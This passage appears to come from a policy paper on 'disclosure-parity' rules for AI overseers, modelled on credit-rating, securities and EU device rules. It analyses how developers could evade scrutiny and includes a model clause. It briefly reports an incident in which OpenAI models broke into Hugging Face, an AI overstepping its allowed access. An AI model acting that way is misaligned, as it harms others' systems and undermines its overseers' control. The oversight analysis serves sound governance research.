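The EU register also has a gap that an AI rule should avoid. It covers studies that a company commissions to support an EU application, so a study commissioned only for American regulators appears to fall outside it. American regulators had asked for some of the nine pesticide studies that Mie and Rudén found missing from EU dossiers. Rule 17g-5 is similarly limited to information provided "for the purpose of" a rating. An AI rule could instead define evidence by its subject. For example, it could cover any test of a model's dangerous capabilities or safeguards, whatever the developer's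 reason for running it.

### Which overseers receive it

Under Rule 17g-5, the hired agency keeps a website listing the products it is rating, with the date it began rating each one and the address of the website where the arranger posts the evidence. Other registered agencies can use both websites free of charge. Kane (2020), who then ran the SEC office in charge of rating agencies, explained in *The SEC’s Office of Credit Ratings and NRSRO Regulation* that the rule was meant to get these other agencies to publish ratings nobody had paid for. Investors could then spot ratings that an agency had inflated to please its customer.

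This doesn't seem to have happened. Three trade associations, CREFC, MBA and SIFMA, say in their *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Rule 17g-5 under the Exchange Act* (2025) that they know of no unpaid rating since the rule took effect in 2010. Their members bear the cost of posting the evidence, and they want the SEC to drop that duty, so they have a reason to call the rule useless. But the SEC had already recorded a similar industry comment, that very few agencies had asked for access, in its *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019), and it told its staff to look into whether the rule was working. The rule may still have had some effect, since a hired agency may be more careful if it knows that a competitor could check its work.

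Competing agencies have little reason to read the files, because nobody pays them for the extra rating and the rule discourages browsing. An agency that opens the files on ten or more products in a year loses access the next year unless it rated at least a tenth of those products. Kane asked whether agencies should also be able to use the files for published commentary, which would have given them another reason to read the files.

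AI overseers are in a better position because a government institute or regulator has its own budget and its own reasons to judge the model. A parity rule should therefore have developers send evidence to named bodies that already judge models, and should not require those bodies to publish a verdict.

Regulation FD goes further and makes the company disclose the information to the public. That requirement would be too broad for AI, where a detailed test result could help an attacker. The regulation's exceptions would also be too generous. A company can share information privately with anyone who "expressly agrees" to keep it confidential. An AI rule with that exception would cover almost nothing, since evaluators routinely sign such agreements.

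A parity rule is also harder to apply across borders. Rule 17g-5 exempts products that foreign issuers sell only outside the United States, partly because foreign regulators had warned that the rule could disrupt their markets and conflict with local law. A national AI rule would meet less resistance if it required developers to give the country's own overseers whatever they had given to foreign ones. Britain, for example, could make that a condition of selling a model there without telling developers what to give US overseers. Parity would be complete only once every country had such a rule.

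### When it must arrive

If a company deliberately gives an analyst important news, Regulation FD requires it to tell the public "simultaneously". If it does so by accident, it must tell the public "promptly". eCFR's *Definitions* sets the limit at 24 hours after a senior official learns of the mistake, or the start of the next day's trading if that is later.

Researchers disagree about how well this works. Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson (2013), in *Regulation FD*, reviewed the research and concluded that the rule had removed the advantage of favoured investors and analysts. But Campbell, Twedt and Whipple (2016), in *Did Regulation FD Prevent Selective Disclosure?*, argue that the early studies had serious design weaknesses. In their own study, they found that 20% of the abnormal trading volume in the hours immediately before and after companies filed news under the rule came in the hour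 before. When the news was important and bad, price movements before the filing predicted those after it. Some of this trading may have followed accidental leaks that the company was already correcting, but the pattern suggests that some investors often knew the news first.

An hour's delay matters much less to an AI overseer, which may take weeks to reach a verdict. What matters more is that no overseer decides before all of them have the information. The petition against Rule 17g-5 shows the problem with requiring simultaneous disclosure. Arrangers have to post what they tell an agency orally "at the same time", but they often can't record the conversation, and writing it up takes a while. According to the petition, they often use written correspondence instead, which is slow. An AI rule could give developers two working days to share a written note of a meeting.

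Rule 17g-5 also has a more serious weakness as a template, which is that it controls when recipients get evidence but not when they act on it. A developer could send the results of an easy test to every overseer at once, get the lenient overseer's verdict, then run a harder test and send those results to everyone too. It would have complied fully while still gaining everything it could from the order of the tests and the verdict. If the lenient overseer already favours the AI model, the developer can ask for its verdict before there is any evidence to share.

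A parity rule needs a closing date for evidence. Each overseer should wait to announce its verdict until the developer has declared the evidence complete and all the overseers have had time to read it, though they don't have to announce on the same day.

### Whether earlier refusals count

Article 53 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation has the most useful wording on refusals. A manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. When applying, it must declare any earlier application that another body refused or that the manufacturer withdrew before a decision. The rule has to cover withdrawals because a manufacturer that expected a refusal could otherwise withdraw first and have nothing to declare. A notified body must also tell the others when a manufacturer withdraws, so the others don't have to rely on the manufacturer's declaration.

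The declaration can make a large difference. Suppose three evaluators each start with an even prior, use a threshold of 0.6, and run their own test, which is right 70% of the time. The developer approaches them in turn until one clears the model. If the evaluators don't know about each other, an unsafe model gets at least one clearance with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66.

Now suppose the developer has to declare each refusal. An evaluator with a favourable finding also knows that the previous one had an unfavourable finding. The two cancel out, leaving the evaluator's estimate of the probability that the model is safe at 0.5, so it refuses. Only the first evaluator can clear the model, and an unsafe model's chance of clearance falls to 0.3. The rule also hurts safe models, whose chance falls from 0.97 to 0.7. The developer could still persuade the second evaluator with two favourable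 findings, which would bring its estimate back to 0.7.

The ban on parallel applications suits medical devices because a certificate from any one notified body is valid throughout the EU. It would do harm in AI, where several overseers assess the same model and each decision may have value on its own. Making the developer apply to them one at a time would guarantee the staggered decisions that a closing date is meant to prevent. A drafter should therefore copy the declaration but allow parallel applications.

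Nobody seems to have measured whether Article 53 has reduced shopping among notified bodies. The FDA considered a similar disclosure duty for ethics boards and dropped it after finding little evidence of a problem. But declaring a refusal takes little more than a paragraph in an application, so it may be worth requiring even if shopping is rare.

### Who keeps the file

Regulation FD lets companies publish news either in a filing with the SEC or by another method that reaches the public broadly, such as a press release. This flexibility makes compliance hard to check. In the sample described in Duke University's *Selective Private Disclosure* (2023), companies made no Regulation FD filing in 44.8% of the years studied. The author thinks it highly likely that they disclosed something privately in those years. But some may have used press releases instead of filings, and the filings can't show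 how many.

Under Rule 17g-5, the arranger keeps the evidence and the hired agency keeps the list of products and start dates. If an agency begins a rating that never appears, a competitor watching the list might notice. Arrangers must also show which information is current, so nobody relies on an outdated version.

A similar split would suit AI. The developer could keep sensitive files on its own secure system, leaving fewer copies to steal, while an overseer keeps an index of every test and delivery. The index should include a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Any overseer could then confirm that its file matched the others' without seeing their copies.

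### What happens to a developer that breaks the rule

A 2005 court decision apparently weakened the effect of Regulation FD without changing its wording. In its first attempt to enforce the rule in court, the SEC sued Siebel Systems, a software company, over statements an official made in private meetings. The SEC argued that these contrasted with the company's public statements, but a federal judge rejected the case.

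Ali and colleagues found that share prices moved more in response to analysts' forecasts and recommendations in the year after the decision than in the year before. This suggests that analysts were learning more in private. The extra movement was 0.09 percentage points a day, about an eighth of the effect of the companies' own public announcements. It was larger when analysts mentioned a recent meeting with managers. The rule doesn't cover foreign companies listed in the United States, and they showed no significant increase.

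The effect lasted about four years and faded after the SEC began enforcing the rule again in 2009. During those years, private disclosure did not differ significantly from its level before Regulation FD. The evidence is indirect, because nobody outside the meetings knows what managers said, but the comparison with foreign companies makes a general market trend an unlikely explanation. Securities lawyers also told the researchers, in surveys and interviews, that the decision had made managers less worried about liability. An AI parity rule that nobody enforces could probably lose most of its effect in the same way.

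The sanction could be a refusal or a delay instead of a fine. Under the EU's study rules, an application that relies on a study the company failed to notify is invalid unless the company can justify the omission. If the company notifies the study and reapplies, EFSA waits six months before it starts to check the new application. Leading medical journals have long refused to publish trials that weren't registered at the start. Overseers without legal powers could use this kind of sanction, since any of them can decline to give a verdict on an incomplete file.

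Rule 17g-5 also binds the arranger indirectly, by forbidding the agency to issue the rating without the arranger's written promise. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and METR could likewise agree to require such a promise before they assess a model, without waiting for new legislation. A developer that refused would have no assessment from any of them to show customers.

### How the rules compare in numbers

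The earlier example of a lenient and a strict overseer can show how much each kind of rule achieves. Both overseers have a prior of 0.5 that the model is safe. The lenient one clears the model at 0.6 and the strict one at 0.8. The developer designs its tests to win as many clearances as possible.

| Rule | Expected clearances per model | Chance that the model is unsafe and the lenient body clears it |
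|---|---|---|
| None: the developer speaks to each body privately | 1.458 | 1/3 |
| Everything is public, but the bodies decide at different stages | 1.458 | 1/3 |
| Both bodies decide on the same evidence | 1.25 | 1/8 |
| The bodies decide in stages, but the lenient one reopens its verdict | 1.25 | 1/8, after reopening |
| Both bodies see all the evidence, and it settles the question | 1.0 | 0 |

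Publishing everything makes no difference if the developer can still release evidence and seek verdicts in stages. Khantadze and colleagues point out that staged disclosure lets a sender reduce or avoid the disadvantage of having to disclose publicly. A rule that requires full transparency but sets no closing date could therefore add a lot of paperwork without better protecting the lenient body.

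The fall from 1.458 to 1.0 happens because the developer loses 11 clearances, all of them for unsafe models. Of the 24 models, 12 are safe, and both bodies clear all 12 under every rule in the table.

Parity does not reduce the strict body's loss. The body wrongly clears 3 of the 24 models under each of the first four rules. With a threshold of 0.8, each wrong clearance adds 0.8 to its loss and each wrong refusal adds 0.2, so its loss is 2.4. Its loss would be the same if it refused all 24 models without looking at any evidence. The strict body benefits only from better tests, so it needs the right to choose some of them. The last row is an ideal, since no current test settles whether a model is safe.

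Reopening is as good as a common closing date only if someone can undo the deployment. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, although that does not reverse harm already done. If the developer has published the weights, the lenient body can withdraw its clearance but cannot recall the copies, and the chance that an unsafe model stays in use because of that clearance remains 1/3. Overseers may also be reluctant to reverse their decisions. If the lenient body reopened only half of the cases it should, the developer would average 1.354 clearances and the chance of a lasting wrong clearance would be 0.23.

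The same example shows roughly how strong the sanction must be. A developer that secretly breaks the rule wins 35 clearances per 24 models, compared with 30 if it complies. If overseers permanently cancel both bodies' clearances whenever they discover a breach, a developer no longer gains by cheating once they catch at least one breach in seven. If they catch only one in ten, they would need a fine as well. A fine with no cancellation would have to be worth about two clearances.

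### A model clause

The clause below assumes that a law, or an agreement between overseers, lists the bodies it covers. The time limits are suggestions.

1. *Before starting a safety test, the developer must enter the test, the model version and the planned number of runs in an index that an overseer keeps. Any outside organisation running the test must make its own entry.* This follows the EU's study register and tells overseers how many results to expect. "Safety test" should mean any test of dangerous capabilities, safeguards or harmful behaviour, whatever its purpose. Developers run many tests automatically, so they could register a group of tests once and let software record each run.

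2. *The developer must give every listed overseer the results of every indexed test, and all other safety evidence that it or anyone acting for it gives to any overseer in any country. It must send each item to all of them at the same time, and a written note of any oral evidence within two working days.* The first part reaches results that the developer has shown to nobody. The second part stops it from giving one overseer a fuller explanation than the rest, and "anyone acting for it" covers contractors. The word "material" is missing on purpose.

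3. *If the law prevents an overseer from receiving an item, the developer must tell that overseer that the item exists, what it concerns and who has seen it.* Some results will be classified, and an overseer that knows of a gap can at least allow for it. Where even the existence of a test is secret, the best substitute may be an official with the right clearance who confirms whether the missing result would weaken the case for release.

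4. *No confidentiality agreement may stop a listed overseer from telling another that it has reviewed a model, what it found or what evidence it used.* Without this line, a developer could use contracts to restore the secrecy that the rest of the clause removes. It also lets overseers ask each other who has actually examined the evidence, which is the simplest defence against rubber-stamping. They would still have to keep the information from everyone else.

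5. *The developer must declare every refusal, adverse finding and withdrawn request for review that concerns the model or an earlier version of it.* This adapts Article 53. It includes adverse findings because many AI overseers publish opinions and never formally refuse anything. It includes earlier versions because a developer could otherwise make a small change and call the result a new model. The developer can explain what it has since repaired.

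6. *No listed overseer may give a verdict until ten working days after the developer has declared the evidence complete. Each may require further tests of its own choice before then.* The first sentence moves the example from 1.458 clearances to 1.25. It also prevents a developer from asking a friendly overseer to decide before any evidence exists. The second sentence gives the strict body some protection from tests that the developer designed to be easy. Overseers would share those results too.

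7. *If new evidence appears after a verdict, the developer must send it to every listed overseer within two working days, and each may reopen its verdict. The developer may not publish the model's weights until every listed overseer has given a verdict or missed its deadline.* A developer could declare the evidence complete after an easy test, win the lenient body's clearance, and then run a harder test for the strict one. Reopening removes what it would gain. The wait applies to published weights because nobody can recall them. It doesn't give every overseer a veto, since a refusal ends the wait just as a clearance does.

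8. *If the developer breaks this clause, its clearances for the model are suspended until 30 days after every overseer has the missing evidence. If it did so knowingly or recklessly, the regulator may cancel them and impose a fine.* An honest mistake then costs time, as it does under the EU's study rules. "Knowingly or recklessly" resembles the test for an intentional disclosure in Regulation FD. Overseers with no power to fine could adopt the first sentence alone by withdrawing their published opinions until they had seen the evidence.

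## How disclosure-parity rules can backfire, and what can be done

A parity rule gives developers new reasons to avoid demanding reviewers and to run fewer tests. Either response could defeat the rule if developers can choose their reviewers and how much they test. Partial sharing, leaks, cost and delay can also do harm, but a better-drafted rule can deal with most of these problems.

### Avoiding the demanding reviewer

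If every later reviewer and customer learns of a refusal, a developer may stop applying to anyone likely to refuse. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) models this choice, using examples such as academic journals. Researchers often submit a paper to a top journal first, then to a less demanding one if it is rejected. The second journal's readers usually don't learn of the rejection.

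In the model, a demanding reviewer certifies only high-quality products, and an easy one certifies any acceptable product. Neither reviewer makes mistakes. Applicants don't know the quality of their own products, and a second application takes time. For AI, "high quality" could mean that a system meets a strict safety standard as well as a basic one.

Suppose an acceptable model has a 0.4 probability of being high quality. It is worth 1 to its developer if customers know it is high quality, 0.8 if they can't tell, and 0.1 if they know it is not. Waiting for a second review cuts the developer's payoff by a tenth.

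If all developers go straight to the easy reviewer, each gets 0.8. One developer then considers trying the demanding reviewer first. It would gain 0.2 if its model is high-quality, for an average gain of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If the reviewer refuses and nobody finds out, the developer still gets its 0.8, but the delay reduces that by a tenth, for an average loss of 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048. The average gain is larger than the average loss, so the developer tries the demanding reviewer first. The others do the same, and customers learn to treat the easy certificate as a sign of an earlier refusal.

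If customers can see refusals, a developer that fails the first review ends up with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 instead of 0.8, a loss of 0.71. The average loss from trying rises to 0.6 × 0.71 = 0.426, far above the 0.08 the developer could gain, so every developer skips the demanding reviewer.

| | Refusals hidden | Refusals visible |
|---|---|---|
| First application goes to | Demanding reviewer | Easy reviewer |
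| What customers know about a certified model | Whether it is high quality | Only that it has a 0.4 chance of being high quality |
| Developer's average payoff | 0.454 | 0.8 |

Disclosing refusals therefore leaves customers knowing less, and developers are better off because none of them carries the stigma of a refusal. It can also make products worse. In an extension of the model where developers can invest in quality, they invest less once they all use the easy reviewer, since a better product would get the same certificate. In the example, even an 8.5% chance that customers hear of a refusal is enough to make developers all choose the easy reviewer, assuming, as the model does, that they settle on the outcome that suits them best.

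The remedy depends on who chooses the reviewer. In the final version of their paper, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) conclude that competing certifiers hide refusals because sellers choose their certifier, not because sellers pay them. State licensing exams are an exception, since candidates can't apply elsewhere. If the law required developers to submit every AI model to the demanding reviewer, customers would again learn which models were high quality.

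Compulsory review is not enough if the developer still picks the reviewer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. A developer that feared a public refusal could hire a lenient auditor, but it could not replace the EU AI Office with a more lenient regulator.

The objection applies fully to the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and METR, because all three need the developer's consent. The model clause reduces the problem in two ways. It sends the evidence to every listed overseer, so a developer can't withhold it from a demanding overseer by not asking for a verdict. It also discloses refusals to other overseers but not to customers, whose reaction produces the result in the model. But a developer could still refuse to let a voluntary tester run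 its own tests, or leave a voluntary arrangement.

Voluntary overseers could publish a list of the bodies that a developer chose not to approach. Such a list would be more informative for AI than in the basic model, because developers have usually tested their own systems and have some idea of how good they are. In their 2008 paper, Farhi and colleagues consider the case where some applicants know their own quality. Those who know their products are good go to the demanding reviewer, which makes the easy certificate look worse and gives the other applicants more reason to try the demanding reviewer too.

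### Sharing that helps the developer

Overseers that share information can become easier to mislead. Kerman and colleagues give the example of a company that needs five of nine clients. The company had the same 14/15 chance of success whether the clients were linked in a circle or kept apart. The same could happen to a developer that needs clearance from five of nine overseers.

When the model is safe, the developer sends every overseer a favourable report. When it is unsafe, the developer can mislead each overseer at most half the time. If it misled an overseer more often, a favourable report would no longer raise that overseer's estimate that the model is safe from 1/3 to the threshold of 1/2. The developer can therefore mislead an average of at most 4.5 of the nine overseers. It must mislead five at once to succeed, so it can succeed with at most 4.5/5, or 90%, of unsafe models.

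In the circle, each overseer sees its own report and those of its two neighbours. The developer sends unfavourable reports to two adjacent overseers. Those two and the overseer on each side of them see bad news and refuse, while the other five see only favourable reports and clear the model. By changing which two get the bad news, the developer can still reach 90%. It does worse when overseers share in pairs, because both members of a pair decide the same way. To get exactly five clearances, it has to mislead two pairs and the one overseer without a partner, whom it can mislead only half the time. Otherwise it has to mislead three pairs, which is six overseers.

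A single new link can also help the developer. In another of the paper's examples, the sender needs four approvals from eight receivers, who form two separate groups. Five share through one hub and three through another. The sender's chance of success is at most 11/12. If an ordinary member of the larger group starts sharing with the hub of the smaller one, the sender can succeed every time. When the product is bad, it uses one of two plans, each half the time:

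- It sends a bad report to the smaller group's hub. The three members of that group and the newly linked member see it, and the other four approve.
- It sends bad reports to the three ordinary members of the larger group who have no outside link. They and their hub see the reports, and the other four approve.

These examples count against partial sharing, not parity. Kerman and colleagues prove that the sender's chance of success is lowest when everyone sees everything. The risk is greatest when overseers make bilateral sharing agreements one at a time, as the British and American institutes began to do in 2024.

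A parity rule should therefore require the developer to send each item directly to every listed overseer, rather than rely on overseers to pass it on. Caillaud and Tirole's finding that side conversations may change nothing also depends on one judge being free to withhold the report. Overseers could use the digital fingerprints in the index to quickly spot any difference between their copies.

### Secrecy and leaks

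Some test results are dangerous to share widely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing out a system's more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) adds that publishing exact prompts can make misuse easier and spoil the test, since models may then have been trained on them.

Under parity rules, a result can leak from more places. If each body independently had a 5% chance of leaking a file, sending it to six bodies instead of one would raise the chance of a leak from 5% to about 26%.

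A leak can help a competitor even if it contains nothing useful to an attacker. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a danger and can issue a public warning without technical details. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may conclude from the warning that it is falling behind and speed up its own research.

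Suppose 60 of every 100 dangerous findings come from laboratories with a lead, and the rival wants to speed up if it thinks the chance of a lead is above half. Laboratories with a lead have more to lose, so they keep quiet more often. If the gains and losses fit the model, 10 of the 60 issue a warning, as do 10 of the other 40. After a warning, the chance of a lead is exactly half, so the rival is undecided and speeds up half the time, or 10 times in all. If a rule made all 100 findings public, the rival would put the chance of a lead at 60% and speed up all 100 times.

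Defenders would also learn about 100 findings instead of 20, so publication might still be worthwhile. But its risks are a good reason to send evidence to overseers without publishing it. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel can sharply reduce how often a public warning makes the rival speed up. Publishing facts that have little to do with danger calls for the same caution. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that developers might start to race if they saw a competitor devote more computing power to its internal AI research.

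Tiered access can keep most of the benefit of parity. Every listed overseer would see that a test took place, what it covered, how many times the developer ran it and a summary of the results. Staff with the right clearance could read the full results. Only a few specialists would see the most dangerous methods. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends a similar split for benchmarks, with overall results public and the details available only to authorised reviewers.

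Overseers could read the full results at the developer's offices, which would avoid making more copies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes how other fields do this. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms and have read-only access to a bank's systems. In American patent cases, lawyers inspect source code on the owner's computers, and the owner logs every visit. Reviewers still remember what they read, so some regulators restrict where they can work next. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

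On-site reading also limits what a court can obtain from an overseer. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer could reasonably fear that its evidence would reach an opponent this way. A rule can require overseers to warn the developer of such a demand where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep the material confidential.

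Developers could use a sealed deposit for results that even cleared staff shouldn't read yet. As soon as the test ended, the developer would give overseers a summary and give a third party an encrypted copy of the result, so that the developer couldn't later lose or alter it. Overseers could open the deposit after an incident, or once the developer had fixed the flaw.

But an overseer that decides before opening the deposit has only the developer's summary, so the deposit mainly deters false summaries. In the earlier example of a lenient and a strict overseer, cheating stopped being worthwhile once they caught one breach in seven and permanently cancelled both clearances. Opening one deposit in seven at random would give the same protection if opening a deposit always exposed a false summary. It would not catch a test that the developer never deposited, so the developer must enter each test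 in the index before running it.

Disclosure rules are harder to write when national security law limits what a developer can share. The model clause requires a developer to tell an overseer when the law prevents it from sharing a result. The overseer might assume the result was bad, as it should when a developer chooses to stay silent, but that assumption would be unjustified if the government classified every result of that kind, good or bad. Governments should therefore decide which categories of results to classify before the tests take place. If they classified only the bad results, the overseer would be right to assume that a withheld result was bad.

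Where even the existence of a test is secret, no rule can give every overseer the same evidence. Secrecy defeats parity for that test.

### Cost, delay and learning from earlier tests

Disclosure-parity rules would give AI overseers more to read. Ethics boards complained about extra work when the FDA considered making researchers disclose earlier reviews. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* expects on-site reviews to place a relatively heavy burden on evaluators, because few organisations are qualified to do them. Such reviews could take staff away from testing models before release.

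Parity should be less burdensome than that, since most of the evidence already exists and sending another copy takes little effort. Reading it takes more work, so a rule could require a short summary in a common format and let each overseer decide which files to open. The rule could also apply only to the most capable models. Standard contracts and a named contact at each developer, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends for on-site reviews, would also help.

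Waiting for all the overseers also delays models that are safe. In the example of 24 models, a common closing date prevents the lenient body from clearing five unsafe ones. If it delays each of the 12 safe models by ten working days, the total delay is 120 working days, or 24 for each wrong clearance prevented. The delay seems worthwhile if an unsafe model could do serious and lasting harm, but less so if the safe models would help defenders fix software flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

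Under the model clause as written, even an overseer that found an immediate danger would have to wait until the closing date. The delay should apply only to clearances, because the developer in the example gains from early clearances but not from early refusals.

Another objection is that when overseers test one after another, later ones can learn from earlier ones. For example, a fault might be equally likely to be in any of four areas, with two bodies that each have time to check two. If the second body knows which areas the first checked, it can check the other two, and together they are certain to find the fault. If both choose at random, they find it only 75% of the time.

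The index solves this problem by listing tests before they start, so the two bodies can divide the work and test at the same time.

Planning is not always enough, because one result can suggest a test that nobody had thought of. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recounts that they had to ask how OpenAI had put together the data they were analysing, and then requested a more complete set of transcripts.

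Overseers can keep this kind of learning if they test one after another but clear the model only once all the results are in. The model clause lets them ask for more tests before the closing date and share what they find. It should also extend the deadline, perhaps by five working days, when a late result raises a new concern. Otherwise, an overseer that received the result on the ninth day would have almost no time to follow it up. It might be sensible to limit each overseer to one extension, so that no single body could delay a release indefinitely.

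### Less testing by developers

The most serious objection is that a developer that must report every test may run fewer. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) models a sender that can gather evidence in secret and choose what to show. The sender would be better off if it could promise not to gather any. But if evidence is cheap enough, it gathers some anyway, and the receiver benefits.

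Requiring developers to register tests in advance could make that promise believable. In the earlier example of a safety test scored from 0 to 100, some developers never ran the test, and the overseer assigned 33 to any that disclosed no score. A developer that ran the test in secret could show a score above 33 and hide a lower one, so it would receive about 56 on average, about 22 points more than if it hadn't tested.

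With a reliable index, the overseer would know that a developer with no entry hadn't run the test, and would assign it a score of 50. A developer that ran the test would have to report its score, which would also average 50, so it would pay for the test and gain nothing on average. The rule would remove the reward for testing along with the opportunity to hide bad results.

Developers have other reasons to test. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and a company that wants to avoid another such incident will look for faults whether or not it has to report them. The example shows that the rule weakens one incentive to test, but it doesn't show that testing would fall.

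Even so, a parity rule should require a minimum amount of testing. Overseers could publish a list of required tests and treat a file without them as incomplete. Then a developer could no longer get a score of 50 by leaving the test out. This works well when an overseer can block the model, but less well when the developer can release it without the overseer's verdict.

If the list of required tests is fixed, a developer could run those tests and stop, even though unexpected faults are the ones most likely to need a new kind of test. Overseers therefore need the right to add tests of their own, as the model clause allows, and ideally the access to run them. Without a minimum or a right to add tests, the rule could fail, because overseers would all receive the same evidence but there might be very little of it.

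Penalties should apply to hiding a result, not to getting a bad one. A developer that finds, reports and repairs a fault should be able to ask for a new test of the repaired model. The index could also let developers enter routine checks on unfinished versions as a group, with a summary of the results. It should still require the full results for any version that goes to an overseer, because developers could otherwise label every embarrassing test as routine.

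A voluntary rule would still put developers that follow it at a disadvantage. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that voluntary on-site reviews could expose well-intentioned developers to legal and reputational risks while shielding those that don't take part. A voluntary index of tests would have the same problem. Overseers could reduce this disadvantage by stating publicly which developers keep an index and which don't, so that customers don't mistake a lack of reported faults for a good safety record.
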